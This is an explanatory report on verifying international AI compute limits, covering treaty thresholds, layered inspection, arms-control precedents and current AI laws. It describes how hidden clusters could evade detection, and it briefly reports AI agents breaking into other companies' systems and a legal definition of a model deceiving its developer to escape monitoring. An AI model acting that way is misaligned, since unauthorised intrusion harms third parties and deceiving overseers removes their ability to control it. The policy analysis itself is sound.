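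| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above | H100s needed to break the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s | About 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No level given | About 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | About 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | About 80,000 |

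Only the bans at 10²⁷ FLOP come close to being verifiable by a search for undeclared sites. A site with 80,000 H100s would be difficult to hide. A site with 10,000 would be easier to hide but would need about eight years to break the ban. Miotti would also forbid clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre those faster than about 100,000. A cluster at the lower limit is the smallest that satellites reliably find when nobody is trying to hide it.

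The other bans require far better detection than sensors can provide. Eight hundred H100s draw about 1 MW, about as much as a large hotel, and 80 fit into a shipping container. The licensing rules in the two more permissive proposals have the same weakness, since 800 chips could also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

The draft treaty would rely mainly on tracking chips and moving them into monitored buildings. Because its limit on cluster size is low, inspectors who find an unregistered cluster of 100 H100s would not have to prove what the chips computed to show that the owner had broken the agreement. But the treaty's limits on cluster size and training do not quite match, since a cluster of exactly 16 H100s would escape monitoring yet could pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which training requires monitoring, in about 18 days.

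### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and records its work | Shows most about what the chip does | Hackers or an untrusted manufacturer could defeat it |
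| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work explains all the computing | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Leaves a margin of error, and needs trusted computers for reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
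| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no permission | Other countries may not trust the findings |

Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements rather than including them in the six, because a determined state could get around them.

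The six layers are not fully independent. A government that selects a small, loyal staff and watches them closely weakens whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies at the same time. The technical layers mainly cover chips that inspectors can reach. They rely on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on hardware that blocks forbidden work, to prevent hidden data centres, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge. A secret site filled with older chips before the agreement began might therefore be subject only to the three layers that depend on people and intelligence.

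The technical layers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress. Precise measurement might require making and installing a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

### Whether physical access can replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement. They accept that most of the methods they examine need years of research but argue that physical access can "often substitute" for technology that is not ready.

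Inspectors could probably verify the location of declared chips now by counting them and installing cameras, without waiting for secure location checks. The main difficulty is the number of sites. Visiting each of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW once a year would mean 40 to 120 visits every working day, so an agreement would first have to exempt most sites or move the AI chips into fewer buildings.

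Access to a data centre is less useful for checking what the chips are computing, because an inspector standing beside a server cannot see its calculations. Inspectors can, however, restrict what the chips are able to do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128 that can exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but it could not easily join a large training run.

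Suppose the outside link carries 100 kilobytes a second, or roughly 100,000 characters of text. An update for a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take

70,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 700,000 seconds, or about eight days.

Under the limit on link speed, a training run of 100,000 steps that exchanged updates only every 500 steps would still need 200 exchanges, and the exchanges would take more than four years. Better compression would shorten this, and services that produce video would need a faster link. But inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing the operator's code.

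The most reliable restriction is to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt, because inspectors can easily check that a building has no power. However, the operator also loses all lawful use of the chips, and access to declared buildings will not reveal a building that nobody knows about.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

How much access a government will allow is a political question. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

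Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Other disagreements remained, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the type that required intrusive inspections.

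The two countries also set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, which required no inspections. They could agree on measures they could check from outside and on measures that needed no checking. If AI negotiations go the same way, a cap on very large data centres would be easier to agree on than a ban on particular workloads.

### Assurance and secrecy

Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis. An inspector who measures a chip's power use to look for forbidden training might also learn how the operator's models work.

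Daley thinks that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more secrets from the same measurements. If the host responds by restricting access, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand further inspections.

Careful design can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s without opening the canisters. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose running compliance tests on the same kind of sealed computer used for reruns. The host could check that only a short verdict left the room, whereas stealing a large model could require copying terabytes of data.

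This works best while the computer reports compliance. If it reports a violation, the accused state will dispute the finding, and inspectors will need more detail to settle the matter. Baker and colleagues accept that an investigation might have to reveal more, including the operator's code in an extreme case. The accused state would then have to give up most of its secrecy when trust is lowest.

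Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor them. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Both might value advance warning of the other's large runs. But a country that expected to gain a lead large enough to be permanent would have little reason to join, however much sensors improved.

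### Adequate rather than certain

Arms control has never required verification to catch every violation, and a treaty can still be worthwhile if small ones go unnoticed. In 1988, the US arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate a widely used standard, under which verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to stop the violator from benefiting.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon similarly describe the IAEA's task as detecting, in time, the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. They urge people working on AI verification not to plan around the worst case, though they recognise that governments find this harder as the possible consequences grow.

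An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity, and the parties would have to keep lowering it because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and it has stayed the same for decades. Suppose the significant quantity for AI is 10²⁶ FLOP and inspectors may miss a site with 5,000 H100s. That site would need about 19 months to reach it, which gives informants and investigators some time to find the site. If the quantity falls threefold a year, then two years later the same site would need only about two months. Verification that was adequate when the parties signed the agreement could therefore become inadequate even if inspectors worked just as well as before.

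### The cost of a false accusation

A checker that demands too much certainty may also accuse an innocent party. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government repeatedly reported that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made explosions of the same size look larger. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the results supported the seismologists.

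AI monitors could make the same kind of error if inspectors calibrate them on one country's data centres and use them in another's. Joint tests before an agreement takes effect would help prevent this.

Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous findings in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. Partial penalties would be a further step, intended to stop a state from hiding a serious violation among many doubtful ones.

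Even a temporary shutdown is expensive. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost $4.8 million a day. Partial penalties are harder to justify, because some of the states penalised will be innocent. Such penalties also give a hostile inspector a reason to produce doubtful findings.

It can be equally hard to establish who is responsible for a real violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations by their customers, and governments to report violations by their companies. They would treat failure to report as a sign of complicity. This should not be applied too strictly, because those who fail to report a violation may just not have noticed it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

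### Privacy and the concentration of power

Monitoring strong enough to enforce strict AI rules could give governments more control over companies and citizens. Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. Some verification tools could also switch chips off, which would give whoever controlled them power over the whole industry.

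Baker and colleagues respond by limiting their scheme to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt ordinary computers and most research groups. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards are reasonable for a high threshold, but a limit of 16 H100s would cover many universities and small companies. Falling compute requirements would put pressure on any agreement to lower its threshold.

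Verifying rules on AI research itself would be more intrusive, because researchers can do part of the work without a large cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check such rules and ranks them informally by weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as the loss of privacy. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track individual AI researchers from job to job, which is more intrusive than photographing a company's roof by satellite.

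### What regulators can demand

A government can compel companies on its own territory to hand over records, which gives it an advantage over a treaty partner. But current AI laws differ in how far they let officials check a company's own account.

| Law | What officials can obtain | What depends mainly on the company's report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers to questions, and access to test a model, including its source code | Training compute, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
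| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Nearly all of it, since the law requires no outside audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Most of it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of inspection. Under the EU AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company has to notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative as posing "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. But it has to know that the model exists, and the act does not cover research and development before a model goes on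 the market. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them.

California's law is unusual in addressing developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. Officials receive the developers' conclusions rather than their logs. A false statement would break the law, but someone would have to discover it, which is one reason whistleblower protections matter.

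Reporting duties depend on how a law defines an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may fall outside both categories.

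### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four levels of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess both, and appoint an independent board committee to make sure any problems are fixed. The companies also promise to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

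That promise is a rule on agent behaviour, the last in the table of rules and one of the hardest to check from outside. An auditor inside the company could examine the right evidence, including logs that no satellite or foreign inspector would see. The accord could therefore help find misbehaving agents, but it does not address hidden data centres. Enforcement is weak because the government does not appoint the auditors and there is no common method of testing, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

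### The US–China dialogue

A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but the quoted passages do not mention inspections, limits or verification.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sharing methods could help, since each side would need to understand the other's tests before relying on the results, but it would not let either side confirm that the other had run the tests.

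The incident channel resembles the 1963 US-Soviet hotline. It could help prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent attacked a foreign network, but each government would decide what to tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

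Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the US and Chinese governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. He thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is one likely trigger. Even with such rules, a government could pass on only what its companies had noticed and reported. Australia did not hear about the Medicare incident for 84 days, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know about it either.
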